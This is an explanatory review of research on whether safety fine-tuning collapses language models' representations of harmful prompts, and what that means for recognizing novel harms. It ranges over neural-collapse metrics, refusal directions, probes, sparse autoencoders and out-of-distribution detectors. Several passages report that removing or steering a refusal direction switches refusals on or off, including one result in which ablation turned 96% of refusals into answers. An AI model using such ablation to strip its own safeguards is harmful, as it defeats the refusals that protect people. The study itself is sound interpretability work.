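# Safety fine-tuning, neural collapse and the detection of new kinds of harm

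## What neural collapse is and why it might apply to refusals

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers train the model on example requests and responses, in which requests for help with harms such as weapons or fraud are refused and ordinary requests are answered. These examples cannot cover every kind of harm. If none of them involve stalking and a user asks for help stalking a former partner, the model may refuse because the request resembles the harmful examples in some relevant way, or it may answer as it would any harmless request.

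Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier, late in training, to map all the examples of one class to nearly the same internal point. If safety fine-tuning has a similar effect, with "harmful" as one of the classes, then the model represents requests about weapons and requests about fraud almost identically, in one tight cluster. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in language models and how it would affect the detection of a novel harm, meaning a category absent from the safety training data. The cluster might capture what harms have in common and so include the new one, or it might form by discarding details the model would need to recognize it.

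### One label for many harms

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, of activations for each token. This vector is the model's representation of the text up to that token. The last layer's representation at the prompt's last token determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

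Fine-tuning shapes these representations through the replies the model learns to produce, and the replies in safety data are repetitive. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits them into a stock refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the particular request. The refusal statement hardly varies from one harm to the next, and some datasets contain little besides such statements. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a dataset in which every harmful prompt gets a reply from a fixed set of 20 templates, such as "I must decline that request", which don't indicate whether the prompt was about weapons or fraud.

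"Harmful" is therefore a coarse label. Weapons, fraud, harassment and self-harm differ in vocabulary, victims and law, and a person can usually name the category at a glance, but the templates record only that the model should refuse. Similarly, an image classifier trained to tell animals from vehicles isn't rewarded for keeping horses apart from frogs, though it isn't penalized for doing so either. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) found that distinctions between finer classes can survive such training.

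The stock statement measurably affects behavior. Kim and Kim fine-tuned several open models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 general ones, varying only the form of the refusals. On one test set of harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% when its training refusals gave the statement first and then the rationale. It answered 60% when the statement came last, and 71% when the refusals gave only the rationale. Its compliance with openly harmful prompts stayed between 2% and 6% in all three cases. So a uniform opening leads a model to treat more prompts alike, including some that it should tell apart. But these rates measure only behavior, and they would be the same whether or not the model's representations had drawn together.

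### The four properties and the model behind them

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers well after the classifiers had stopped making errors on their training data. They saw the same four changes in the last layer across three network architectures and seven standard datasets. The descriptions that follow assume C classes of equal size. The class mean is the average representation of a class, and the centered class mean is the class mean minus the average over all classes.

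- NC1, or variability collapse: the representations of each class gather at the class mean.
- NC2: the centered class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle. The name for this shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- NC3: the classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's centered mean.
- NC4: the classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

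The angle in NC2 follows from the centering, which makes the class means sum to zero. If the C centered means all have the same length and the same pairwise cosine, taking the inner product of their sum with any one of them and dividing by its squared length gives 1 + (C − 1) cos θ = 0, so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). Ten classes are therefore about 96 degrees apart, and three are 120 degrees apart. For two classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the cosine is −1, so the predicted arrangement is two opposite points.

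With only two classes, however, NC2 is not evidence of collapse, because centering puts the two class means opposite each other in any network, trained or untrained. NC4 is also weak evidence. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that it held whenever training accuracy neared 100%, regardless of the other properties. For refusals, evidence of collapse therefore has to come mostly from NC1.

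Why should a class shrink to a point at all? The standard explanation uses a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed. It removes everything below the last layer and treats the representation of each training example as a free variable, which training may place anywhere. The justification, as Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, give it, is that modern networks have so many parameters that they can produce almost any representation. Training then means choosing classifier weights W, biases b and representations h₁, …, h_N to minimize

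average of cross-entropy(W hᵢ + b, yᵢ) + penalties on the squared sizes of W, b and the hᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of example i, and cross-entropy is large when the classifier gives the right label a low probability.

Variability collapse follows from this. When W and b are fixed, each hᵢ can be optimized separately. This problem has a single solution and depends on the example only through its label, so two examples with the same label must get the same representation. Zhu and colleagues proved that the only global minima are the fully collapsed arrangements, and that the loss decreases in some direction from every other stationary point. Gradient training that can escape those other points therefore ends in collapse.

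The weakness of this explanation is that the same step removes the input. Yang and colleagues object that a loss of this kind cannot reflect any structure in the data. When applied to refusals, the theoretical model merges weapons prompts with fraud prompts because it contains no difference between them. A real network starts from the words of the prompt, and a language model also starts with everything pretraining has taught it about them. The theorem shows where training would go with unlimited freedom and time, but not how far a given model has gone.

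Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found collapse on training data but not on test images. Yang and colleagues cite the opposite finding by Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), who saw it carry over to test samples and new classes. A new kind of harm is by definition outside the training set, so a tight cluster of training prompts does not by itself show where prompts about it will fall.

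### Two ways to measure collapse, and four points that separate them

Researchers measure NC1 with two covariance matrices. The within-class covariance Σ_W describes how representations vary around their class mean, averaged over the classes. The between-class covariance Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the global mean. The trace of a matrix, Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so Tr(Σ_W) is the total variance within classes.

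The formula from Papyan, Han and Donoho is (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†). The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and leaves the other directions at zero. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) uses a simpler alternative, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). Both fall to zero when every class shrinks to a point, but with two classes they can differ greatly before then.

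In an example with four prompts in a two-dimensional representation space, the harmful prompts are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the harmless ones are at (−4, 2) and (−4, −2). The class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the global mean is the origin. The harmful class has variance 0 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the harmless class has 0 and 4, so averaging over the classes gives Σ_W = diag(0, 2.5). The class means vary only horizontally, so Σ_B = diag(16, 0) and its pseudo-inverse Σ_B† is diag(1/16, 0). The product of Σ_W and Σ_B† is the zero matrix, so the first formula gives 0, which is full collapse. The second formula gives 2.5/16, or about 0.16.

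This happens because, with two classes, Σ_B has only one nonzero direction, the line that joins the class means. The pseudo-inverse is zero in every other direction, so the first formula reduces to the within-class variance along that line, divided by twice the squared distance from each mean to the midpoint. If the point (4, 1) is a weapons prompt and (4, −1) is a fraud prompt, the sign of the second coordinate separates the two categories perfectly, yet the formula still gives zero. In a space of several thousand dimensions, harm categories can differ in thousands of directions without changing the result.

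Moving the points around shows what else each formula picks up.

| Arrangement | Harmful points | Harmless points | (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) | Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, ±1) | (−4, ±2) | 0 | 0.156 |
| Harmful pair turned onto the line between the means | (5, 0), (3, 0) | (−4, ±2) | 0.016 | 0.156 |
| Harmful pair ten times tighter | (4, ±0.1) | (−4, ±2) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Harmful pair ten times wider | (4, ±10) | (−4, ±2) | 0 | 3.25 |
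| Classes ten times farther apart | (40, ±1) | (−40, ±2) | 0 | 0.0016 |

People use "collapse" for at least three of the changes in this table. One is a smaller spread within a class, as when the two members of the harmful pair move ten times closer together. This is the core of variability collapse and the change that would erase the difference between weapons and fraud.

Another is rank concentration, where most of a group's variance lies along one or a few directions, whether or not the total variance shrinks. All of the widened harmful pair's variance is vertical, so the pair is as concentrated as a group can be, even though its two points are farther apart than before. A model could similarly represent harmful prompts along a single direction and still keep weapons prompts at one end and fraud prompts at the other.

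People also use the word "collapse" when classes move farther apart. In the last row, the spread within each class is unchanged, but the ratio has fallen a hundredfold because the class means moved apart. A lower ratio alone therefore cannot show that harmful prompts have become more alike. Showing that requires measuring the spread and the distance separately.

Another problem with the ratio is that it averages over classes, so it can obscure a collapse confined to one class. When the harmful pair moves ten times closer together, its variance falls by a factor of 100, but the overall ratio drops only from 0.156 to 0.125 because the harmless prompts now account for nearly all the variance. Measuring a collapse in one class requires a separate figure for each class.

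### Reading the values

Neural collapse is a limit that finite training never reaches. After about 3,900 training runs with image classifiers, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues concluded that no fixed threshold shows whether collapse has occurred, because the metrics level off at small positive values and their scales vary with the network and the dataset. The researchers instead compare each metric's final value with its value at initialization. In one of their setups, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent ended with an NC1 of 0.05, 99.3% below its initial value.

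Rupa sets working cut-offs of 0.01 for some activation functions and 0.05 for others, but reached them only by switching to a squared-error loss midway through training. Under cross-entropy alone, NC1 stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes over the data, although the network had classified every training example correctly since the tenth pass. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to cross-entropy letting a network keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger, without improving the angles between classes.

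Language models train with cross-entropy, and fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over its data. Many developers also use the optimizer AdamW, and Zhao, Cheng and colleagues never obtained the complete pattern with it. In their best AdamW runs, NC1 fell as low as with any other optimizer but NC3 did not hold, a result they call partial neural collapse. AdamW therefore hinders the full symmetric arrangement much more than it hinders the shrinking of each class, which is the part that matters for refusals.

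We therefore shouldn't expect full collapse in a safety-tuned model, and its NC1 value means little on its own. The natural baseline is the same model before safety fine-tuning, measured on the same prompts and at the same layer. A pretrained model may already place harmful prompts close together because they share vocabulary, so only the change from that baseline can be attributed to safety training.

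### The prediction: collapse on one side

So far the theory concerns classifiers, whereas a language model predicts the next token. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to this case. If the representation space is large enough and training drives the loss down to its lower bound, two contexts (the text so far) converge to the same direction when the same set of tokens follows them in the training data. The cosine between their representations then approaches 1, even if the tokens follow with different frequencies. For example, two contexts with the same set of next tokens would still align if "Sorry" followed one nine times in ten and the other only half the time. This happens because the component of the representation that depends on the set outgrows the component that encodes the frequencies.

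Refusals fit this description well. In the training data, the first token after a harmful prompt is "I", "I'm", "Sorry" or one of a few others, whatever the harm. The first token after a harmless prompt could be nearly anything, since a recipe, a poem and a line of code all begin differently. The model's representations of harmful prompts should therefore draw together while those of harmless prompts stay spread out, so any collapse should be one-sided. In the classifier theory, both classes shrink, forming two opposite points.

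The argument is strongest at the last token of the prompt, just before the stock statement begins, so that is the best place to look for collapse. It is weaker later in the reply, where a rationale about explosives and one about stolen card numbers need different words. The argument is also an extrapolation, because neither of the models on which Zhao, Behnia and colleagues checked their theory learned to refuse anything. Both were transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One had four layers and used a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, and the other had twelve layers and was trained on 100 short stories.

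Training time is another reason for caution. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on toy languages, one of which had 800 inputs with labels such as "red circle" and "red square". After 30 passes over the data, the largest model's representations grouped inputs that shared a color or a shape, although the labels did not reward this. By 10,000 passes this grouping had faded, and the representations had moved toward depending only on the label. The semantic grouping could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. Refusals are a somewhat different case, because weapons and fraud both fall under one label, whereas "red" appears in several. But if safety fine-tuning follows the same order, a short round could end while the harm categories are still easy to tell apart.

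The assumption that refusals are nearly identical now holds less well. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company changed its safety training for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its older training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. The newer method rewards the most helpful reply that stays within the safety policy, which may be a partial answer or a refusal with safer alternatives, so these replies vary with the request. If uniform refusals cause one-sided collapse, models trained this way should show less of it than models trained on templated refusals.

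The prediction is that safety fine-tuning reduces the spread among harmful prompts by a larger factor than the spread among harmless ones, most clearly in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Equal shrinkage in both classes would count against it, as would finding that the two classes only moved apart.

Researchers use other measures for how well a detector handles new harms. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is a metric for out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging an input as unlike the training data without saying what it is. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers train a detector on all their datasets but one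 and test it on the one left out.

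## The case that harm categories stay distinct after safety training

A model can refuse two requests in the same words without representing them in the same way. On one view, a language model learns to represent fraud, weapons and hate speech differently during pretraining, and safety training links these representations to the same refusal without merging them.

If this view is right, researchers should be able to read the category of harm from a model's activations even when the model answers every harmful prompt with "I'm sorry". They should also find a layer or token after which different categories of harm have the same effect on the model.

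### Different directions, much the same effect

Much of the evidence concerns refusal directions. Researchers compute one by averaging a model's representations of prompts it should refuse and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single such direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different reasons for refusing produce different directions.

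The researchers assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets contain requests that a model should decline for safety or policy reasons, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that a model can't properly answer, because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, require an ability the model lacks or treat it as a human being. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. For each set, they computed a direction from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones, using the representation at the token just before the reply.

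In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for the safety and policy sets and XSTest formed one group, and those for the four unanswerable kinds formed another. Every nearly perpendicular pair had one direction from each group, so these pairs reflect the difference between harmful requests and requests that are merely confusing or impossible.

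The directions for harm categories lie much closer together. Four of these categories come from the SorryBench benchmark: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. The cosines between their directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, or angles of 43 to 24 degrees. Sampling error doesn't account for these angles, because when Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from fresh samples of 32 prompts, the repeats agreed at an average cosine of 0.98 or 0.99. The four categories therefore have distinct but similar directions.

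The researchers then steered Gemma by adding each direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations while it wrote a reply. They tested each direction on 100 harmful prompts, which the model should refuse, and 100 harmless ones. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything, so the directions can't be told apart at that setting. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful prompts across all 11 directions, while its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%.

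The directions therefore have different effects at a fixed strength, but the weaker ones reach similar results when the strength is raised. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human led Gemma to refuse all the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. At a strength of 30, the crime direction led it to refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 66% of the harmless ones. Both directions produce roughly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones, but at different strengths.

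A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the later layers produce a refusal when the activations extend far enough along one direction u of length 1. Each category's direction dᵢ, also of length 1, then has a part along u and a part perpendicular to it:

dᵢ = cᵢu + sᵢ

Steering along a category's direction with strength α adds αcᵢ along u, whatever the perpendicular part sᵢ is. If two categories both have c = 0.8 and their perpendicular parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between their directions is 0.64, but steering along either has the same effect on refusal. Steering along a direction with c = 0.4 has that effect at twice the strength. Joad and colleagues similarly explain the directions as different combinations of a largely shared set of components.

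The perpendicular parts can still affect the wording of refusals. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, all its refusals cited its own limitations. Along the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. But safety or ethics was also the main reason given along the other three SorryBench directions, so the wording shows that the model distinguishes harm from incapacity, but not that it distinguishes one harm from another.

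Removing directions from the activations gave less clear results. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. But removing a direction that the team computed from a different selection of 32 harmful prompts, all from one benchmark, turned 96% of refusals in the safety group into answers, and 25% of those in the other group. Refusals of different harms therefore seem to share a removable component, while other refusals depend partly on something else. The result also shows that a direction's effect depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it.

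### Seven harm directions over the course of training

Finding distinct directions in a finished model doesn't show what safety training changed. Maruyama and Pace addressed this in an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random initialization to the final instruction-tuned model. OLMo 3 7B is an open model whose developer, Ai2, also publishes intermediate versions. Their harmful prompts covered discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. At each checkpoint, they computed a direction for each category by taking its average representation at one middle layer and subtracting the average for a fixed set of harmless prompts. They also computed a general harm direction from all seven categories together.

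The seven directions never merged. Within about the first thousand training steps, violence and non-violent crime settled close to general harm, and privacy settled farthest from it. This arrangement changed little until supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example replies. The outlying categories, privacy and hate speech, then moved somewhat closer to general harm. This is some evidence of compression, but both categories remained well short of merging with general harm.

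The categories were already arranged similarly at random initialization, before the model had learned anything, so differences in vocabulary between the sets of prompts must account for at least part of the arrangement.

The cosines have another weakness. All seven directions start from the same harmless average, which makes them more alike by an amount that depends on how far away that average is. In a two-dimensional example, the averages for violence and privacy are fixed at (4, 1) and (4, −1).

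| Harmless average | Violence direction | Privacy direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | 0.88 |
| (−4, 0) | (8, 1) | (8, −1) | 0.97 |

The cosine rises from 0.60 to 0.97 although the two harms are as far apart as before. If fine-tuning moved harmless prompts away from harmful ones, it would have raised the cosines in OLMo in the same way. The shift of privacy and hate speech therefore need not mean the model represents them more like other harms. The comparison by Joad and colleagues has the same weakness, since 10 of their 11 directions use one pool of harmless prompts. Subtracting the average over all harmful prompts would be a better test, because the result would depend only on how the harms differ from one another.

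Averages also don't measure the spread around them. Two categories could keep the same averages while the prompts in each converged to a single point or scattered until the categories overlapped. Distinct directions therefore don't show whether variability collapse has occurred.

Maruyama and Pace measured spread separately, as the mean squared distance of prompts from their category's average. It fell by several orders of magnitude during pretraining and then leveled off, with nearly identical curves for harmful and harmless prompts. This is only weak evidence against the predicted one-sided collapse, because the averages also shrank toward the origin, so some of the tightening may be a change of scale. The measurements also come from a middle layer, whereas the theory predicts the clearest collapse in the late layers, at the end of the prompt.

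### Reading the category at the end of the prompt

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took measurements at that position in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a paper mainly about preserving refusals when a model samples its words more randomly. They tested whether the last token of a prompt carries the category of harm, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged, on the model's representations of 10,583 harmful prompts. The probe had to assign ten categories, such as violence, privacy and controlled substances, and a prompt could belong to several.

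On 982 new prompts, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.937 at block 22, the block that had worked best on separate validation data. Scores for individual categories ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, the average fell to 0.497, about chance.

If the theory is right, the categories should be hard to preserve here, because Qwen's refusals are nearly uniform. On the harmful prompts of another benchmark, 87 of its 91 refusals opened with "I'm sorry, but I". The word "sorry" first became the leading prediction at block 22 or 23, about the depth at which the probe identified the categories best. A similar probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 in seven models, including Qwen. In Qwen, then, the last prompt token carries both the decision to refuse and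 a good deal of information about the kind of harm.

Much of the category signal may be vocabulary, however. At block 0, the first block, the average AUROC was already 0.903. The last prompt token belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds every user's message, so it is the same for every prompt. Any difference at block 0 must come from the single round of attention by which that token has gathered information from earlier ones. One round can carry over little more than which words the prompt contains, but words like "pills" or "password" often suffice to guess the category. The next 22 blocks added only 0.034. The probe may therefore be detecting traces of the prompt's wording, which survive to block 22 whether or not the model has any more general representation of the harm. (How far probes rely on wording matters more when they face unfamiliar datasets.)

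A probe can also reach a high AUROC when the categories are substantially compressed, because it can separate them by a very small difference as long as that difference is consistent. If every distance among the harmful prompts shrank tenfold, a probe that can rescale its inputs would separate the categories just as well. The result therefore rules out a complete merger in Qwen, but it can't show whether the categories are closer together than they were before safety training. Howard and colleagues did not make that comparison.

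### Harm first, then refusal

If harm categories remain distinct inside the model but its refusals are uniform, the categories must connect to a shared refusal response at some point. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for this connection in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as violence or a refusing tone.

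Yeo and colleagues studied seven categories of harm that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B usually refuse. For each category, they selected the 20 features with the most influence on refusal. Seven features appeared in all seven lists for Gemma, and ten appeared in all seven for Llama. The others appeared in only some of the lists, and the researchers take them to represent particular harms.

They then suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the shared features made the models comply with harmful requests more often than suppressing the specific ones did, even within the category the specific features came from. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect on compliance.

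The researchers also tested the order of events by suppressing the category-specific features. The activity of the shared features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets with a hundred times as many features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. These results fit a sequence in which features for particular harms activate a common group of refusal features, which then produces the refusal.

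Yeo and colleagues kept only the ten features in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, then ranked those by influence. This selection probably raised the proportion of features shared across harm categories and excluded many that distinguish harms without affecting refusal. The number of shared features therefore does not measure how much harm categories overlap in the model as a whole.

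A shared feature may also respond to different things in different categories. In their own sparse autoencoder analysis, Joad and colleagues had a language model label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. One feature got the label "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime, but its label on requests beyond the model's abilities concerned translating or transcribing attached media.

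Other research distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by the tokens where they appear. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found a signal of harmfulness at the last token of the user's text, before the template tokens that lead into the reply. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the finding to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the user's instruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions were taken from the instruction, the similarity was about 0.98, though mostly because the two calculations used overlapping sets of prompts. Harmfulness and refusal can therefore look like the same thing or different things depending on the token where researchers measure them.

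Reblitz-Richardson also investigated what information the decision to refuse depends on. The main experiment used OLMo 3 7B and 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral judgments were opposite. It measured how far the model's refusal signal and moral judgment shifted when activations from one request in a pair were copied into the other. A second version copied only the part of the activations that lies along directions distinguishing moral content from neutral text.

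As the number of these directions grew from one to 16, their share of the full effect on moral judgment rose from 5% to 66%. For refusal, the share reached 27% with three directions and then stayed between 22% and 24%, while a single harmfulness direction produced 33%. In OLMo, then, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by most of the moral information that the model uses for its judgments. However, the sample was small, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal depended on moral content about as broadly as judgment did, with shares of 85% and 79%. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive.

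These results concern moral content rather than harm categories, so they bear on weapons and fraud only by analogy. They do show that a model can represent distinctions that its refusals don't reflect. In OLMo, supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions for moral content by about 40 degrees, but they kept the same number of effective dimensions and a probe still read them without error. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the pretrained model. Post-training therefore added a largely new mechanism for refusing and left the older representations in place.

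Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions carry most of the variance in a model's representations at different tokens. At the template token where the model commits to a reply, the estimate was between 8 and 15 dimensions in all four models. Within the text of the prompt, it was above 33 in each of the three models with a comparable figure. This rank concentration occurs for prompts in general, not only harmful ones. It also doesn't erase the harm categories, since Howard and colleagues could still read ten kinds of harm from the end of the prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the lowest estimate (8.6 dimensions).

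Whether harmful prompts collapse may therefore depend on the layer and token at which their representations are measured. In a single model, the representations could be widely spread at the words that describe the harm and tightly packed just before the reply, so two research teams that measured at different tokens could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

### Classes that survive inside a collapsed cluster

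A cluster that counts as collapsed by the usual metrics may still separate its categories on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs shared one label and cats and ships shared another, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on only the five merged labels. As with templated refusals, the training did not reward the network for distinguishing classes that shared a label.

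The NC1 and NC2 metrics indicated that the network had collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but the two original classes stayed apart within each cluster. The average distance between two airplanes remained smaller than the distance between an airplane and a dog long after the network had stopped making errors on its training data, and the structure was still visible after 1,000 passes over the data.

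To find out how much information remained, Yang and colleagues reduced the representations in each merged class to two dimensions and had a clustering algorithm divide them into two groups without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to recognize the ten resulting groups. The classifier identified the original classes of new photographs with about 93% accuracy, roughly what the same network achieves when it trains on all ten labels.

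With five labels, the NC1 formula covers at most four directions, so it misses some of this structure. But that is only part of the explanation, because the direct distances also showed that the network had compressed the paired classes. The small differences that remained were consistent enough to recover the classes almost completely.

A low NC1 in a language model would therefore not prove that safety training had erased the difference between weapons and fraud. A language model is also better placed than the image network to keep such categories distinct, because it begins safety training with distinctions it acquired in pretraining, while the image network learned only from the merged labels. Safety training is usually short, but much longer training might still weaken these distinctions, as it did the groupings in the toy-language transformers.

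The experiment doesn't show that harm categories would survive equally well. Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, and no photograph in the collection belongs to both classes, whereas one prompt can involve fraud, harassment and a privacy violation at once. Yang and colleagues also had the algorithm look for exactly two groups under each label, but no one knows in advance how many kinds of harm a cluster contains. The network's own output distinguished only five classes, so recovering all ten required a new classifier. A probe could likewise find information about a harm in a safety-tuned model even if that information doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

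## The case that a tight harmful cluster helps with new harms

There are two arguments that a tight harmful cluster should help with harms missing from training. The first is that tight clusters leave most of the representation space empty, so an unfamiliar prompt lands away from all of them and stands out. The second is that the harmful cluster forms around what harms have in common, so a prompt about a new harm lands in or near it and the model refuses. Both predictions could hold for the same prompt only if it landed on the harmful side of the space but outside the cluster.

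Both arguments come from research on image classifiers. The evidence from language models bears mainly on the claim that harms share something.

### Empty space around the clusters

Suppose the familiar inputs of one class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a new input lies 3 units from their mean. Its log probability is then 4 lower than that of a familiar input one standard deviation from the mean. If training halves the spread of the class and the new input stays 3 units from the mean, the difference grows to 17.5, and the new input becomes much easier to detect.

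This calculation assumes that the new input stays where it was. If training also moved it to 1.5 units from the mean, it would still be three standard deviations away and no easier to detect than before. So the argument holds only if training pulls familiar inputs toward the mean more than unfamiliar ones.

*Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) is an early test of the idea. The researchers trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and divided each representation by its length. This places all representations on a sphere, so the network can separate classes only by angle, and collapse happens sooner. After 60 passes over the data, NC1 was between 0.15 and 0.17 with this step and between 2.0 and 2.7 without it.

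To detect unfamiliar images, they fitted a normal distribution to each class, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. A new image with representation z gets the score

log Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

where the sum runs over the classes, N is the normal density and π_c is the weight of class c. A low score means that the image lies far from every class and is probably unfamiliar.

The normalized ResNet-18 networks reached an average AUROC of 0.938 after 60 passes when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Unnormalized networks averaged 0.912 after 60 passes and 0.915 after 350. Normalization also made the results more consistent. The worst of 15 normalized networks scored 0.924, compared with 0.848 for the worst unnormalized one after 60 passes.

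Normalization changes more than collapse, so the researchers also tested collapse more directly. They took 15 unnormalized networks after 50 passes and continued training them on a loss built from the collapse metrics, while copies continued with ordinary cross-entropy. After two more passes, AUROC had risen by an average of 0.038 in the networks trained to collapse and 0.008 in the copies. But after five passes, nearly all the networks trained to collapse were past their peak AUROC, so some additional collapse helped detection and further collapse made it worse.

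In a follow-up, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) explained the benefit of normalization differently, arguing that it frees the lengths of the representations from the constraints of neural collapse and so preserves more information. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that collapse is the whole explanation. It applies normalization only when computing a distance-based score, without changing how the network was trained, and detection still improves. Without normalization, short representations get scores that make them look familiar whether they are or not, so some of the gain may come from correcting the score.

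### Unfamiliar inputs at right angles

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a more specific account of where networks represent unfamiliar inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the angle between each class mean and the average representation of unfamiliar images. Over training, these angles approached 90 degrees. The researchers call this property NC5, adding it to the four properties of neural collapse.

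Their detector measures how much of a representation lies in the part of the space that familiar inputs occupy. They find the main directions of variation in the training data and let P project a representation h onto them. The score is

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

If the familiar data vary only horizontally, an input at (4, 0.5) scores 0.99 and one at (0.5, 3) scores 0.16, so the detector would flag the second. For vision transformers, the researchers also multiply this ratio by the classifier's largest output, so the score doesn't depend only on geometry.

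On a vision transformer trained to classify the ImageNet photo collection, NECO had an average FPR95 of 27.5% across five unfamiliar datasets, slightly better than the 29.5% of the best of twelve rival methods. It performed less well when unfamiliar images resembled familiar ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 20% for images of house numbers but 58% for CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs of animals and objects. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the unfamiliar set, NECO's AUROC was 0.70, below the 0.75 from using the classifier's confidence alone. NECO also had limitations on DeiT, a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network. Prompts about a new harm would probably be closer to the CIFAR-100 case, since they share much of their vocabulary and form with familiar prompts.

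The theory behind NECO also applies only to the average of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two unfamiliar inputs lie at (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their average, (0, 1), is at a right angle to the horizontal axis and scores zero, but each input scores 0.95 and looks familiar. Ben Ammar and colleagues note this gap and rely on their experiments for individual inputs.

With only two classes, "harmful" and "harmless", the centered class means lie on a single line. A prompt with a new kind of harm that lay at a right angle to that line would get a low NECO score, and a detector could flag it. But the prompt would have no component along the line that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, so nothing would trigger a refusal. The empty-space argument therefore supports adding a detector for unfamiliar prompts, but doesn't predict that the model itself will refuse new harms. *Controlling Neural Collapse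 Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) considers detection together with transfer, which is the subject of the other argument.

### Collapse that carries over to new classes

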